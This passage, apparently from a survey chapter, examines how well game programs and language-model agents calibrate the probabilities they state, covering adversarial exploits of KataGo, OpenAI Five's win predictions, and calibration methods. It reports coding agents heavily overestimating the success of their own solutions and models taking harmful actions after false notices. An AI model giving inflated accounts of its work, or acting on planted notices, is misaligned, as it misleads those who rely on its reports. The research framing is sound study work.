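In a typical loss, KataGo's displayed chance of winning stayed above 99 percent for most of the game, then collapsed, often one move before it lost the ring. In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo's estimate passed 90 percent before move 10. KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189, and even a player with a few months' experience might have found the move to do so. In other games, KataGo's estimate swung wildly before settling near zero. The adversary's estimates of its own chances changed more slowly and were less extreme.

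Longer searches corrected some of the errors. In ten positions where KataGo had missed its last chance to win, it chose a losing move every time with 1,600 simulations, but a winning move in eight of them with 500,000. However, the adversary in those games had trained only against short searches. In five positions from games that KataGo lost while using a million simulations per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion simulations.

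These results are compatible with good calibration in self-play, where such rings are rare. If one in 10,000 of the positions where KataGo shows a 99 percent win probability contained a doomed ring, and KataGo lost every one of those games, the observed win rate at that level would fall by only about 0.01 percentage points, too little to see in a reliability diagram. But an adversary steers nearly every game into such a position. A program's calibration therefore depends on how often each kind of position comes up, and an opponent can change that. A human can do this too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the technique from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo bot on a public server.

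KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions with the ring. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo with 32 simulations per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new version, the adversary won 47 percent of 400 games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move.

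Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. One was KataGo's own training on such positions, which had continued in the meantime. For another, they alternated between training the adversary and training KataGo, for nine rounds. For the last, they trained a new Go program with a transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the fault lay in the type that most Go programs use. They then trained new adversaries against each:

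| Defended program | Simulations per move | New adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

All the adversaries in the table exploited some version of the ring. Another adversary found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and beat the December 2023 version in 91 percent of games at 512 simulations. The defences did help. One more adversary beat the version from the nine rounds in 81 percent of games at 512 simulations, but only 4 percent at 4,096. The win rates show that correcting the predictions for known traps didn't stop new traps from working, but we can't tell from them alone how confident the defended programs were when they lost.

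### OpenAI Five's prediction of its own result

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players each try to destroy the main building in the other team's base while defending their own. Each player controls one character, called a *hero*. OpenAI Five, a program that controls all five heroes on a team, beat the world champions in April 2019. Its developers had added a win-probability output so they could see what it predicted.

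Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain how they trained this output. A game lasts about 45 minutes, but the program trained on segments of 30 seconds, so only about one segment in 90 contained the result. Every other segment needed a substitute label, and the developers used the program's own prediction at the end of that segment:

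label = 1 or 0 (win or loss), in the last segment of a game;

label = the predicted win probability at the end of the segment, in all others.

Suppose the network starts by predicting a 50 percent chance of winning in every situation. It first learns from the final segments that a team attacking the enemy base with all its heroes alive nearly always wins, so its prediction for that situation rises to, say, 95 percent. Segments that end in that situation then get 95 percent as their label. Over many games, information about the result reaches earlier and earlier segments, back to the opening.

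Errors spread from later segments to earlier ones in the same way. If the network shows 90 percent at minute 30 in situations that the team wins 80 percent of the time, the segments just before minute 30 get labels that are 10 points too high. Training on the final segments should eventually correct this, but the correction has to spread back through every segment in between.

Berner and colleagues write that this procedure trains the output "to a degree of calibration and accuracy", but they give no figures for the calibration. Instead, they plot the predictions that successive versions of a second program, trained from scratch, made for one game against the world champions. As training went on, these predictions approached the ones that OpenAI Five had made during the game. However, the predictions of two similar programs could converge without matching the frequency of wins.

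The paper says explicitly that another output, the prediction that a hero will soon help destroy a particular enemy building, is not a calibrated probability. The developers discounted this prediction by how far in the future the event was, with a time scale of two minutes. The output for a building certain to fall in exactly two minutes would therefore be about 37 percent.

The program used its win probability to pick heroes before a game, but not to choose actions during play. The teams take turns picking, and the choice matters because the heroes' abilities interact. Since little else differs at the start of a game, the program's first prediction in effect estimates how well one line-up does against another. The developers constructed an artificial opening moment for each of the 11 million possible match-ups and searched for the best picks (OpenAI, 2018). At each turn, the program picked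 the hero with the highest predicted win probability if the opponents then made the picks that were worst for it.

That assumption affects how to read the numbers during the selection. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives another example from the match against the champions, in which the program's estimated chance of winning rose from 52.8 to 65.1 percent after the humans' first pick. The earlier estimate already assumed that the humans would make the best pick according to the program's own numbers, so any other pick would raise it. The rise is evidence of a human mistake only if the estimates behind it are accurate.

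### Three predictions in August 2018

On 5 August 2018, OpenAI Five played three games in San Francisco against a strong team that included four players with professional experience. According to VentureBeat, the program posted its first prediction in each game's public chat. In the third game, the audience deliberately picked a bad line-up of heroes for OpenAI Five.

| Game | Predicted chance of winning | Result |
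|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Won in under 22 minutes |
| 2 | 76.2% | Won in under 25 minutes |
| 3 | 2.9% | Lost after almost 36 minutes |

Each prediction favored the side that won. Human observers, by contrast, thought the line-ups in game 1 were about even. In game 3, its estimated chance of winning rose to 17 percent at one point before the program lost.

Three games can't establish calibration, because there is only one result at each predicted level. If OpenAI Five's three predictions were exactly right, the probability of these results was 0.95 × 0.762 × 0.971, or about 70 percent. Under a more cautious forecast of 70, 70 and 30 percent, it would have been 34 percent, so the results support OpenAI Five's numbers over that forecast by only about two to one. They support a forecast of 100, 100 and 0 percent even more strongly, although such certainty would have been reckless. Measuring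 the win rate at the 95 percent level alone with a standard error of 2 percentage points would take about 120 games.

A much larger set of games followed in April 2019, when OpenAI let the public play against the program for four days. Berner and colleagues report that the program won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games. Excluding the 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, it still won about 99 percent. When the program plays against itself, exactly one side wins each game, so calibrated predictions at the start must average 50 percent across the two sides. The same predictions would have been far too low against the public, unless the choice of heroes had already made the program almost certain to win nearly every game.

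## Probabilities stated by language-model agents

Stockfish, KataGo and OpenAI Five produce win probabilities with a formula or network output that their developers fitted to game results. An agent built on a language model usually has no such formula or output. It writes "70 percent" the same way it writes the rest of its answer, so the number may not reflect how it chose its action.

### A number written as text

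A language model generates text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities. If a model playing a game writes that it chooses A and has a 70 percent chance of winning, both the letter and the number are produced this way. Nothing in this process requires the model to estimate its chances first and then pick the option with the higher estimate. The stated number can affect the choice only if the model writes the number first, because each token is chosen based on the text before it.

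A token's probability is how likely the model is to write that token, which differs from a probability the model states in its text. When the model is about to write its chance of winning, for example, it might give the token "70" a probability of 40 percent, "80" 35 percent and "60" 25 percent. The stated chance of winning will then be 60, 70 or 80 percent, depending on which token the model writes.

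Token probabilities for the names of the options are choice probabilities, and they can be very poor estimates of anything else. For *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), researchers at the AI company Kensho gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an unfinished sentence about someone blindly drawing a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red ones. The chance of red is 50.3 percent, but the model gave the word "red" a probability of 99.7 percent. That is a very poor estimate of the chance of drawing a red marble, but it is exactly the probability that the model will write "red" next, if the software draws the word from those probabilities.

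Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the token probabilities for the answer change along the way. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) interrupted a model at many points while it reasoned about its next step in a maze, and made it choose a direction immediately. The direction it eventually took had an average probability of 35 percent in the first tenth of the reasoning and 92 percent in the last quarter. The token probabilities displayed for such an agent would therefore depend mostly on when the software read them. Users often can't get them anyway. Kensho notes that OpenAI doesn't release them for most of its recent reasoning models. The stated probability is therefore the easiest to display.

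Stated probabilities depend on how the user asks for them. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked models how likely a statement was, before and after giving them a new piece of information. The 15 set-ups included recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. When asked for a single number, the models often gave one at the very end of the scale. Asking for five weighted estimates instead made this less common in every set-up, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. Introducing the new information with "Someone said that" made the models change their probabilities by 2 to 9 points less in 13 of the set-ups, which may be reasonable, since hearsay deserves less weight. But the answer format isn't evidence about the statement, so it shouldn't affect the probability. Jhang had no true probabilities to compare with, so the experiment can't show which format is better calibrated.

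### The hidden king

*Confident at the moment of action*, the paper on Regent Chess, compares stated probabilities with the actual location of the opponent's royal piece. Each player can secretly transfer royal status from the fourth turn on, and again after 15 further moves. The software logs each transfer, so the paper's author, Bhushan Joshi, could check where the opponent's royal piece stood each time the model gave its move and its list of squares.

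The main model was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a low-cost Google model. Joshi examined the captures it made on squares where it had just put the probability of finding the royal piece at 50 percent or more. In the first batch of games, none of 22 such captures hit the royal piece. In a second batch, run to check the result, one of 40 did. With calibrated probabilities, at least 31 of the 62 captures should have hit it.

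Over all captures in the first batch, the model's Brier score was 0.1445, where lower is better. A uniform guess, which ignores the position and gives each of the opponent's remaining pieces the same probability, scored far better, at 0.0203. With 13 pieces left, a uniform guess gives each about 8 percent, so a wrong guess has a squared error of only 0.006. A wrong guess at 80 percent has a squared error of 0.64, more than 100 times as much.

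Joshi also tested four other configurations, on far fewer captures:

| Model | Correct captures at 50% or more | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 | 1.6% | 0.3–8.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 | 14.3% | 4.0–39.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 of 24 | 29.2% | 14.9–49.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, longer output allowed | 4 of 10 | 40.0% | 16.8–68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 | 50.0% | 21.5–78.5% |

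The last four intervals overlap so much that the order of these configurations could be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro may even be calibrated. If it gave those eight squares an average probability of 60 percent, we would expect four or five correct captures. The severe failure is therefore established for one cheap model, and the table gives some reason to think stronger models do better.

Captures are also a biased sample, like the chosen options discussed earlier. Joshi points out that a piece the model can capture is less likely to be the royal one, so probabilities that were right over all squares could still be too high for captures. To avoid this bias, he also scored every square the model named on every turn, except the opening turns, when the rules guarantee that the king is still royal. The model's Brier score was again worse than a uniform guess's, by 0.059 in the first batch and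 0.070 in the second, so the bias explains at most part of the failure.

Another objection is that the task may be impossible, but that wouldn't justify putting 80 percent on a single square. A calibrated player who can't tell where the royal piece is should spread the probability across the pieces. All the games were against one fixed program, which transfers its royal status at nearly random times. Joshi found that an observer who knew a transfer had happened could often narrow down the new royal piece, with the right one among the top three guesses 83 percent of the time. But nobody could tell when a transfer had happened, and none of the predictors he tried, including one he built for the purpose, reliably beat a uniform guess.

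Flash-Lite may be overconfident about everything. It was the worst calibrated by a wide margin in a comparison of 15 models on general questions, which Joshi cites. He replies that general overconfidence would be spread evenly, whereas 99.3 percent of the gap to the uniform guess came from high-confidence captures. That reply is weak because the Brier score squares errors. A wrong 80 percent forecast adds 64 times as much to the score as a wrong 10 percent forecast, so nearly all of any overconfident model's excess will come from its most confident mistakes. The result is better read as an example of that model's overconfidence than as a special problem with hidden information. The study also has a single author, and nobody has yet repeated it against an opponent whose transfers depend on the position.

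Joshi also tested whether the captures followed the stated beliefs. In 91 captures, the model had listed at least two possible squares that turn. The captured square was on the list 24 times and missing from it 67 times (73.6 percent). Pairing captures and lists at random would have produced about as many matches, so the lists didn't help predict what the model would capture.

This isn't necessarily irrational. The model could name only a few squares, and a chess player has good reasons to take an undefended rook whether or not it is royal. In one game, the model gave two squares 70 and 20 percent and gave a third square nothing. It then captured the piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons, so it would be a mistake to read the 70 percent as the reason for the move. The captured piece turned out to be royal and the model won, so a leaderboard that scores only results would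 count the game as a success.

### Coding agents that predict their own success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can tell if they will complete a task, using 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Each task is a change to real software, typically involving several files, and automated tests determine whether the solution works. The agents used GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which were among the strongest models at the start of 2026.

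For each task, one agent wrote the solution and another agent, running on the same model, estimated the probability of success. Before the work began, the estimating agent could read the task and the existing code but couldn't run anything. During the work, it saw the first agent's progress at 25, 50 and 75 percent of the steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished solution. In a variant of the review, the instructions told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The table shows the average estimates in percent:

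| Model | Actual success | Before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 70 | 67 | 63 | 47 | 73 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 99 | 87 | 80 | 67 | 77 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 64 | 58 | 37 | 17 | 61 | 47 |

After reviewing solutions that the same model had written, Gemini 3 Pro predicted a 77 percent success rate, but the actual rate was 22 percent. All three models' estimates were too high at every stage, except that Claude's average was 10 percentage points too low three quarters of the way through.

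The agents' estimates fell during the work almost equally on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed, and the two averages stayed within about 5 points of each other. The fall therefore doesn't show that the agents were noticing their mistakes. An engineer who stopped the work whenever confidence dropped would have stopped successful attempts as well as failed ones.

The estimates also did poorly at separating successes from failures at the other stages. AUROC, a standard measure of this, is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The estimates made before the work scored 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude. The ordinary reviews scored 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55, although the reviewer could see the whole solution. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a tidy-looking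 solution makes the reviewer more confident and draws its attention away from the difficulty of the task. With only 100 tasks, the differences aren't statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that seeing the solution didn't clearly help.

A comparison with a fixed number shows how little the estimates were worth. A screen that showed 35 percent for every GPT task would have a Brier score of 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.23. GPT's reviews scored 0.40. The corresponding figures are 0.17 and 0.65 for Gemini, and 0.20 and 0.36 for Claude. None of the methods that the paper compares before or after the work, including the search for bugs and several ways of combining estimates, did better than the fixed number. (The fixed number has the advantage of hindsight, since it requires knowing the overall success rate.)

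Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its estimates by 12 to 15 points. GPT's estimates fell by the same amount on good and bad solutions, so the request didn't make it better at spotting failures. Gemini's and Claude's fell further on the bad ones, but the difference was again not statistically significant. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave an 85 percent chance of success to a one-line change that failed. The reviewer that looked for bugs gave it 25 percent after finding that a later part of the program would drop the new information.

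Models' favouritism towards their own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT rated its own solutions 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's solutions higher, by 19 points. Each model was overconfident about both its own solutions and the other's.

Later models may do better, and the agents in this study had none of the training that can make stated confidence more accurate. But a smaller gap between predicted and actual success wouldn't necessarily mean that newer models were better at estimating their own chances. If a new model solved 70 percent of the tasks and still predicted 77 percent on average, its overconfidence would shrink from 55 points to 7 even if its estimates were as uninformative as before. Detecting a real improvement would require comparing the models' AUROCs, or testing the new model on tasks that it solves as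 rarely as the old model solved these.

### Whether models act on the numbers they state

Even a well-calibrated stated probability may have no connection with the agent's actions. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested this connection by asking seven models for their confidence and then, in a separate conversation, giving them a decision that their confidence should affect.

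In the first experiment, the models estimated the probability of future events and then bet on them at the odds from a forecasting website. Suppose a model gives an event 70 percent and the website's odds imply 40 percent. A dollar on "yes" pays $2.50 if the event happens, so by the model's own estimate it returns $1.75 on average, compared with 50 cents for a dollar on "no". To maximise its expected money, the model should put everything on "yes". No model bet on the side implied by its own estimates more than 79 percent of the time, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side more than half the time. Most of the models could do the arithmetic, since they bet correctly on a fair coin at unfair odds.

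If the models saw the market's odds only when they placed their bets, a sensible revision of their estimates could explain small bets but not bets on the wrong side. A model that moved from 70 percent toward the market's 40 would still be above 40, so "yes" would remain the better bet. Unless the models had some reason to move past the market's figure, their bets must have come from something other than their earlier estimates.

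The other experiments found a weak connection between confidence and behavior. When the models could look up the answer to a trivia question, they tended to do so more often when their confidence was low, but for some models the correlation was close to zero. When a user told them their answer was wrong, they tended to stick to answers they were confident in. GPT-4o did this most consistently, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, was no more consistent than small open models. Across the experiments, better-calibrated models were hardly more consistent than others, with an average correlation of 0.17. Seven models are too few to measure such a correlation well, and all date from 2025 or earlier.

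*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) finds a similar gap in a simpler decision, whether to answer a question. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses four, answering is worthwhile only above 80 percent confidence. The models' stated confidence was often informative enough to guide this decision, but they mostly kept answering even when the penalty was high. They would have scored better by answering only when their stated confidence was above the threshold.

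*Beyond Belief* (2026) tested five models with false notices and requests that would lead to harmful actions if the model believed the notice. Four of the five were more likely to act on notices they rated as more credible. But a low rating didn't reliably stop a model from taking the harmful action. Asking for the rating first sometimes made the harmful action less likely, so a test that asks for a belief before observing the action may make the two seem more closely connected than they normally are.

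MafiaScope, a program for studying language models in the party game Mafia, avoids this problem by putting its questions in a copy of the conversation. In the game, a secret minority, the Mafia, plays against the other players, who try to identify its members through discussion and vote to eliminate suspects. After each public message, the program sends every player private questions about the others' roles. The players then continue from the original conversation, which contains neither the questions nor the answers. The Mafia won 84 of 120 games with the questions and 89 of 120 without them, so the questions had no detectable effect on its win rate (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026, *MafiaScope*).

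In 30 games of Mafia, the players were overconfident in their beliefs but mostly voted in line with them. When players were 80 to 100 percent confident about someone's role, their confidence averaged 89.6 percent, but they were right 61.4 percent of the time. They voted against the player they had just ranked as most suspicious in 176 of 204 votes, or 86 percent, compared with about 24 percent expected by chance. Actions matched beliefs much more closely than in Regent Chess, probably because players have little reason to vote in Mafia except to act on a suspicion, whereas they capture pieces in chess for many reasons.

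The choice of question still matters. In one game, a player called Bailey ranked Gray as the most suspicious player while also labelling Gray an innocent villager with 75 percent confidence. Bailey then voted against Gray, which matched the ranking but contradicted the label. The answers were also unstable. When Karpov and colleagues asked the same question five times at each of nine fixed points, 42 of the 90 pairs of answers disagreed. Most of the disagreements came from introductions and night actions, when players have little information, but a display based on a single answer would hide them.

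*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds that a model's stated confidence is more closely related to its later behaviour than to the truth. On this view, "90 percent" is closer to a sign that the model will stick with its answer than to an estimate of the chance that the answer is right. This interpretation fits Mafia well but is hard to reconcile with the betting results, so it probably holds for some kinds of decision and not others.

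A model may also contain better information than it states. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple formulas called *probes* to read hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, from the numbers inside three open models as they played. In four of five tests, the probes were more accurate than the models' own answers. Choosing the best action given the probes' estimates would have raised the models' payoffs in about 95 percent of games. Because the researchers trained the probes on the right answers, this shows that the information was present, but not that the models used it. Writing a belief into the prompt affected the models' actions more than the internal estimates did, though it didn't consistently improve their results.

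Reasoning before acting seems to narrow the gap. In the maze experiment, Okcu and colleagues estimated how much value the model lost by not taking the best action given its internal information. The loss fell from 0.47 to 0.27, on the scale of their value estimates, when the model could reason first. Even with reasoning, the model in three examples correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. The experiment used one small model, gpt-oss-20b, so larger reasoning models may have a smaller gap than most of these studies suggest.

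### Choosing at a stated rate

If a language model writes that it will choose A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent, we can check this by repeating the decision many times and counting its choices. Yang and Zhang (2025) ran this kind of test on eight models in *Failure to Mix*, asking each to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" 45 percent of the time, it did so in 2 of 100 attempts. All the models switched abruptly from nearly always answering "0" to nearly always answering "1" as the requested probability passed 50 percent. Raising Gemini's temperature to the maximum made practically no difference.

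The models understood the task. In a genetics problem where the best policy was to answer A 40 percent of the time, the five models tested worked out the 40 percent correctly but almost never answered A. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measures this gap between describing a distribution and sampling from it. The error is the share of probability placed on the wrong options, so a model that should choose A 60 percent of the time but always chooses A scores 0.4. The error was 0.03 when models described a distribution and 0.52 when they produced one choice at a time. None of seven other wordings of the request brought the second figure below 0.43.

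Temperature doesn't help much because it changes only how the software picks each token. If a model's reasoning nearly always concludes that A is more likely, A will be nearly certain by the time the model writes its answer. Asking for several choices in one reply brings the average closer to the target, but Yang and Zhang found that the later choices compensate for the earlier ones, so the sequence is far more regular than a series of random draws.

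These failures have persisted into late 2026. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) repeated the test in November with six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, at nine probabilities from 1 to 99 percent. None reliably chose at the requested rates, even when shown their earlier choices, but giving them access to a random number generator mostly solved the problem. A model that should choose A 60 percent of the time can then draw a number between 0 and 1 and choose A if it is below 0.6. The three commercial models in the test aren't their makers' strongest, so the most capable systems might manage without the generator, but there is no evidence yet that they do.

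Foster also had the models play a game in which they had to work out the rates themselves. One player chooses Top or Bottom and the other chooses Left or Right, at the same time. The first number in each cell is the first player's prize, in units of a basic amount:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

If the first player chooses Top with probability p, the second player expects p + 2(1 − p) from Left and 2p + (1 − p) from Right, which are equal when p is one half. As in the poker example, the first player must keep the opponent indifferent, so the equilibrium rate for Top is 50 percent whatever the size of the prize k. With k = 8, the six models chose Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of cases when they could reason first, and people in an earlier experiment did so 96 percent of the time. An opponent who noticed this could always play Right and get the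 larger payoff of 2 almost every time.

With k = 2, the models chose Top about half the time, which is the correct frequency. But Foster had varied the order in which the prompt listed the options, and Google's Gemma 4 chose the first one listed in all 1,440 cases. Top came first in half the prompts, so Gemma chose it half the time. A reliability diagram that pooled all the prompts would show perfect calibration at 50 percent, though anyone who could see the order could have predicted every choice Gemma made.

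Most of the models could still be exploited in this game even with the random number generator. It lets a model carry out the rates it has chosen, but an opponent can still exploit a model that has chosen the wrong ones. A designer could go further and have the surrounding software draw the action from the percentages that the model writes. The displayed percentages would then be calibrated as choice probabilities, for the same reason as those of any agent that draws its actions from its own softmax.

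## Methods for making the numbers calibrated

Sampling an agent's actions from the percentages it displays calibrates its choice probabilities but not its outcome probabilities. Outcomes depend on more than the agent's choice, so developers have to fit outcome probabilities to actual results, either by correcting the percentages after training or by training the agent to produce better ones.

### Correcting the percentages after training

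The simplest correction relabels the percentages without changing the agent. It starts from the log-odds of a displayed probability p, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50 percent, positive above and negative below. *Temperature scaling* divides z by a number T, and *Platt scaling* multiplies it by a and adds b:

temperature scaling: p′ = σ(z / T)

Platt scaling: p′ = σ(a · z + b)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which turns log-odds back into a probability. To find T, or a and b, the developer collects past cases, each with the percentage shown and a label of 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't. The developer then chooses the values that give those outcomes the highest probability.

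Temperature scaling with T at about 1.6 corrects the agent in the earlier example, changing its predictions of 10, 50 and 90 percent to 20, 50 and 80 percent, which match how often they came true. But temperature scaling can only move a percentage towards 50 or away from it, so it can't turn a prediction above 50 percent into one below. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) tested the method on an agent answering Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the agent's confidence in its last step fell from 0.686 to 0.436, which is still very high. An error of about this size would be expected if the agent rarely succeeded and temperature scaling could only lower its confidence towards 50 percent.

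Platt scaling can move a percentage from one side of 50 to the other because it adds b. Stockfish's win formula has the same form, with the raw score in place of the log-odds, so each refit is a Platt fit. Neither method helps an agent tell successes from failures, since both keep the percentages in the same order (as long as a is positive). When Gemini 3 Pro reviewed its own code, it estimated a 77 percent chance of success on average, but only 22 percent of the solutions worked. Its estimates barely distinguished working solutions from failing ones, so a Platt fit would show something close to 22 percent for every task.

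The correction also depends on which actions have labels and whether those labels are right. In the earlier example of moves shown at 60 percent, the moves that the program played won 45 percent of the time, but the others would have won 66 percent. A correction fitted to the game log would change the displayed probability to 45 percent for all of them, which is right for the played moves but 21 points too low for the rest. Zhang and colleagues had a language model mark their agents' answers, and it agreed with human experts 90 to 95 percent of the time. If an agent succeeds on 10 percent of tasks and the judge mislabels 5 percent of the successes and 5 percent of the failures, 14 percent of the tasks will be labeled successes, and the corrected probabilities will be too high.

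### Success probabilities beside learned values

Some earlier researchers tried to give each action a success probability from the start. Many agents learn action values, or Q-values, in units of reward, which mean little to a user. Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, contrast a robot that explains a left turn by its Q-value of −0.181 with one that gives the turn a 73.6 percent probability of reaching the goal. They propose three ways to get this probability.

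The first method is to count how often each action succeeds in each situation. The agent records every attempt and divides the number of successes by the number of attempts. The count covers all of training, so it includes attempts from before the agent was any good. If an agent fails 50 of its first 100 attempts and then succeeds 200 times in a row, the estimate is 83 percent, although the agent now succeeds every time.

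The second method keeps a table of success probabilities P beside the Q-values and updates it after each action:

P(now) ← P(now) + α · [success + P(next) − P(now)].

"Success" is 1 if the action has just completed the task and 0 otherwise, and α sets the size of the update. If the table lists a 50 percent probability of success for the current action and 90 percent for the next, an α of 0.3 raises the first to 62 percent. The agent still chooses actions by their Q-values, so designers can shape the rewards without changing what the probabilities mean.

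The third method calculates the probability directly from the Q-value, which saves memory:

P = 1 + ½ · log₁₀(Q / R).

R is the reward for finishing the task. (The full formula also allows for random movements and limits the result to between 0 and 1.) The formula can give wrong probabilities because Q-values normally shrink with distance from the goal. With the discount of 0.9 per step that Cruz and colleagues used, an action that is certain to succeed in ten steps has a Q-value of 0.35 · R, and the formula gives it a 77 percent chance of success instead of 100 percent. An action that has a 35 percent chance of winning immediately, and otherwise earns nothing, has the same Q-value, so the formula also gives it 77 percent.

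Cruz and colleagues chose the logarithm because its curve resembled the results of the other two methods. They then judged the second and third methods by how closely their results matched the counts, using correlation and squared error. This comparison shows that the methods agree in those tasks, but it doesn't test calibration against new attempts.

### Calibrating the planner's model of the world

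Another approach corrects the predictions that a planner uses to compare actions. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) does this for agents that learn a model of what each action leads to and then plan with it. Suppose an action leads to a good state, worth +1, 80 percent of the time and otherwise to a bad state, worth −1. Its average reward is 0.6. If the model predicts only a 60 percent chance of the good state, the planner calculates an average reward of 0.2 and may reject the action.

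The method adds a calibration step to the usual training loop. The agent acts, records what happened and trains its model on part of the data. It then uses the rest to fit a correction, such as Platt scaling, to the model's predictions. The agent plans with the corrected model, collects new data and repeats the process. The labels are the states that followed, so nobody has to judge whether a task succeeded.

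In one test, a planner ordered perishable goods for a simulated store, using sales records for 100 popular items from a supermarket chain in Ecuador. Without the correction, the planner ordered too little. The correction raised waste from 1.0 to 2.2 percent of the units shipped but cut shortages from 5.4 to 2.8 percent. The total of wasted and missing units fell 18 percent, from 20,506 to 16,793.

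Malik and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model gives the correct average value for a policy, but that value can be wrong if the agent changes how often it takes each action. Suppose the reward is 1 in the good state and −1 in the bad one. One action leads to the good state 90 percent of the time and another 50 percent, and the agent has used them equally often. A model that predicts 70 percent for both is calibrated on that data, and it gives the right average reward, 0.4, if the agent keeps using them equally. But the planner can't use it to identify the better action, and the model would still predict 0.4 for an agent that always took the first action, whose true average is 0.8. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that a calibrated model may be useless for choosing actions, and that an uncalibrated one can work well if it ranks them correctly.

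### The best prediction during an episode

A display of success probabilities usually changes as the agent works, while the result arrives only at the end. To score such a display, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues extend the Brier score over the whole episode. If p(t) is the prediction after t steps and Y is the final result, 1 or 0, the score for step t is the average of

(p(t) − Y)²

over many episodes. This gives a separate score for each stage of the task.

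If a share v of the episodes with the same history up to step t succeed, the best prediction at that step is p(t) = v, which minimizes the average error because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. This v is the chance of success from that point if the agent continues with its usual policy, which is its value function. Developers can therefore calibrate a display with existing methods for learning value functions.

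The value function can differ greatly from an action probability. In the paper's two-step task, for example, the first action secures success and the agent picks the second at random.

| | Action probability | Value function | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Step 2 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

If a screen showed the action probabilities as chances of success, their Brier score would be 0 at the first step and 0.25 at the second, the same score as always showing 50 percent. The value function scores 0 at both steps. The 50 percent is still perfectly calibrated as the probability that the agent will choose the action.

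Platt scaling could relabel that 50 percent as 100, but the same figure may need a different correction in another situation. Suppose a robot's chosen action has a probability of 50 percent in two equally common situations. In the first, the choice doesn't matter and the robot always succeeds. In the second, it is guessing which of two cups to pick up and succeeds half the time. Platt scaling would show 75 percent in both, which is calibrated on average but 25 points off in each. The correction needs more information than a single percentage to tell the two situations apart.

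### Temporal-difference calibration

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues therefore train a separate network to predict success from the history of the attempt. The robot's own policy stays fixed. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the policy many times and record each attempt and whether it succeeded.
2. Take one recorded attempt and have the network predict the chance of success at every step.
3. Compare each prediction with the prediction at the next step, and the last one with the actual result.
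4. Adjust the network to reduce the squared differences, then repeat with another attempt.

The "temporal difference" is the gap between one prediction and the next. A second copy of the network, updated only occasionally, supplies the next-step predictions so that the targets don't change every time the main network is updated. OpenAI Five learned its win probability in a similar way, over 30-second segments.

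The more obvious method is to label every step with the final result. The choice between the two methods matters when data are scarce. Suppose 100 recorded attempts all reach a point where the robot holds a cup securely, and 80 of them succeed from there. Two of the 100 began with an unusual reach from the left, and both happened to fail. If every step is labelled with the final result, the network learns that the unusual reach never works. With the temporal-difference method, it learns to predict about 80 percent success for that reach, because the reach led to the secure hold. This prediction is better if the reach no longer matters once the robot holds the cup. If the reach left the cup loose in the gripper, the prediction will be too high until the network learns to recognise a loose grip.

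The tests used *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The table gives Brier scores on tasks that the success predictor hadn't seen, averaged over 21 ways of splitting the tasks. LIBERO is a set of simulated household tasks, and WidowX and Franka are real robot arms. "Final result" and "TD" are the two ways of labelling the steps.

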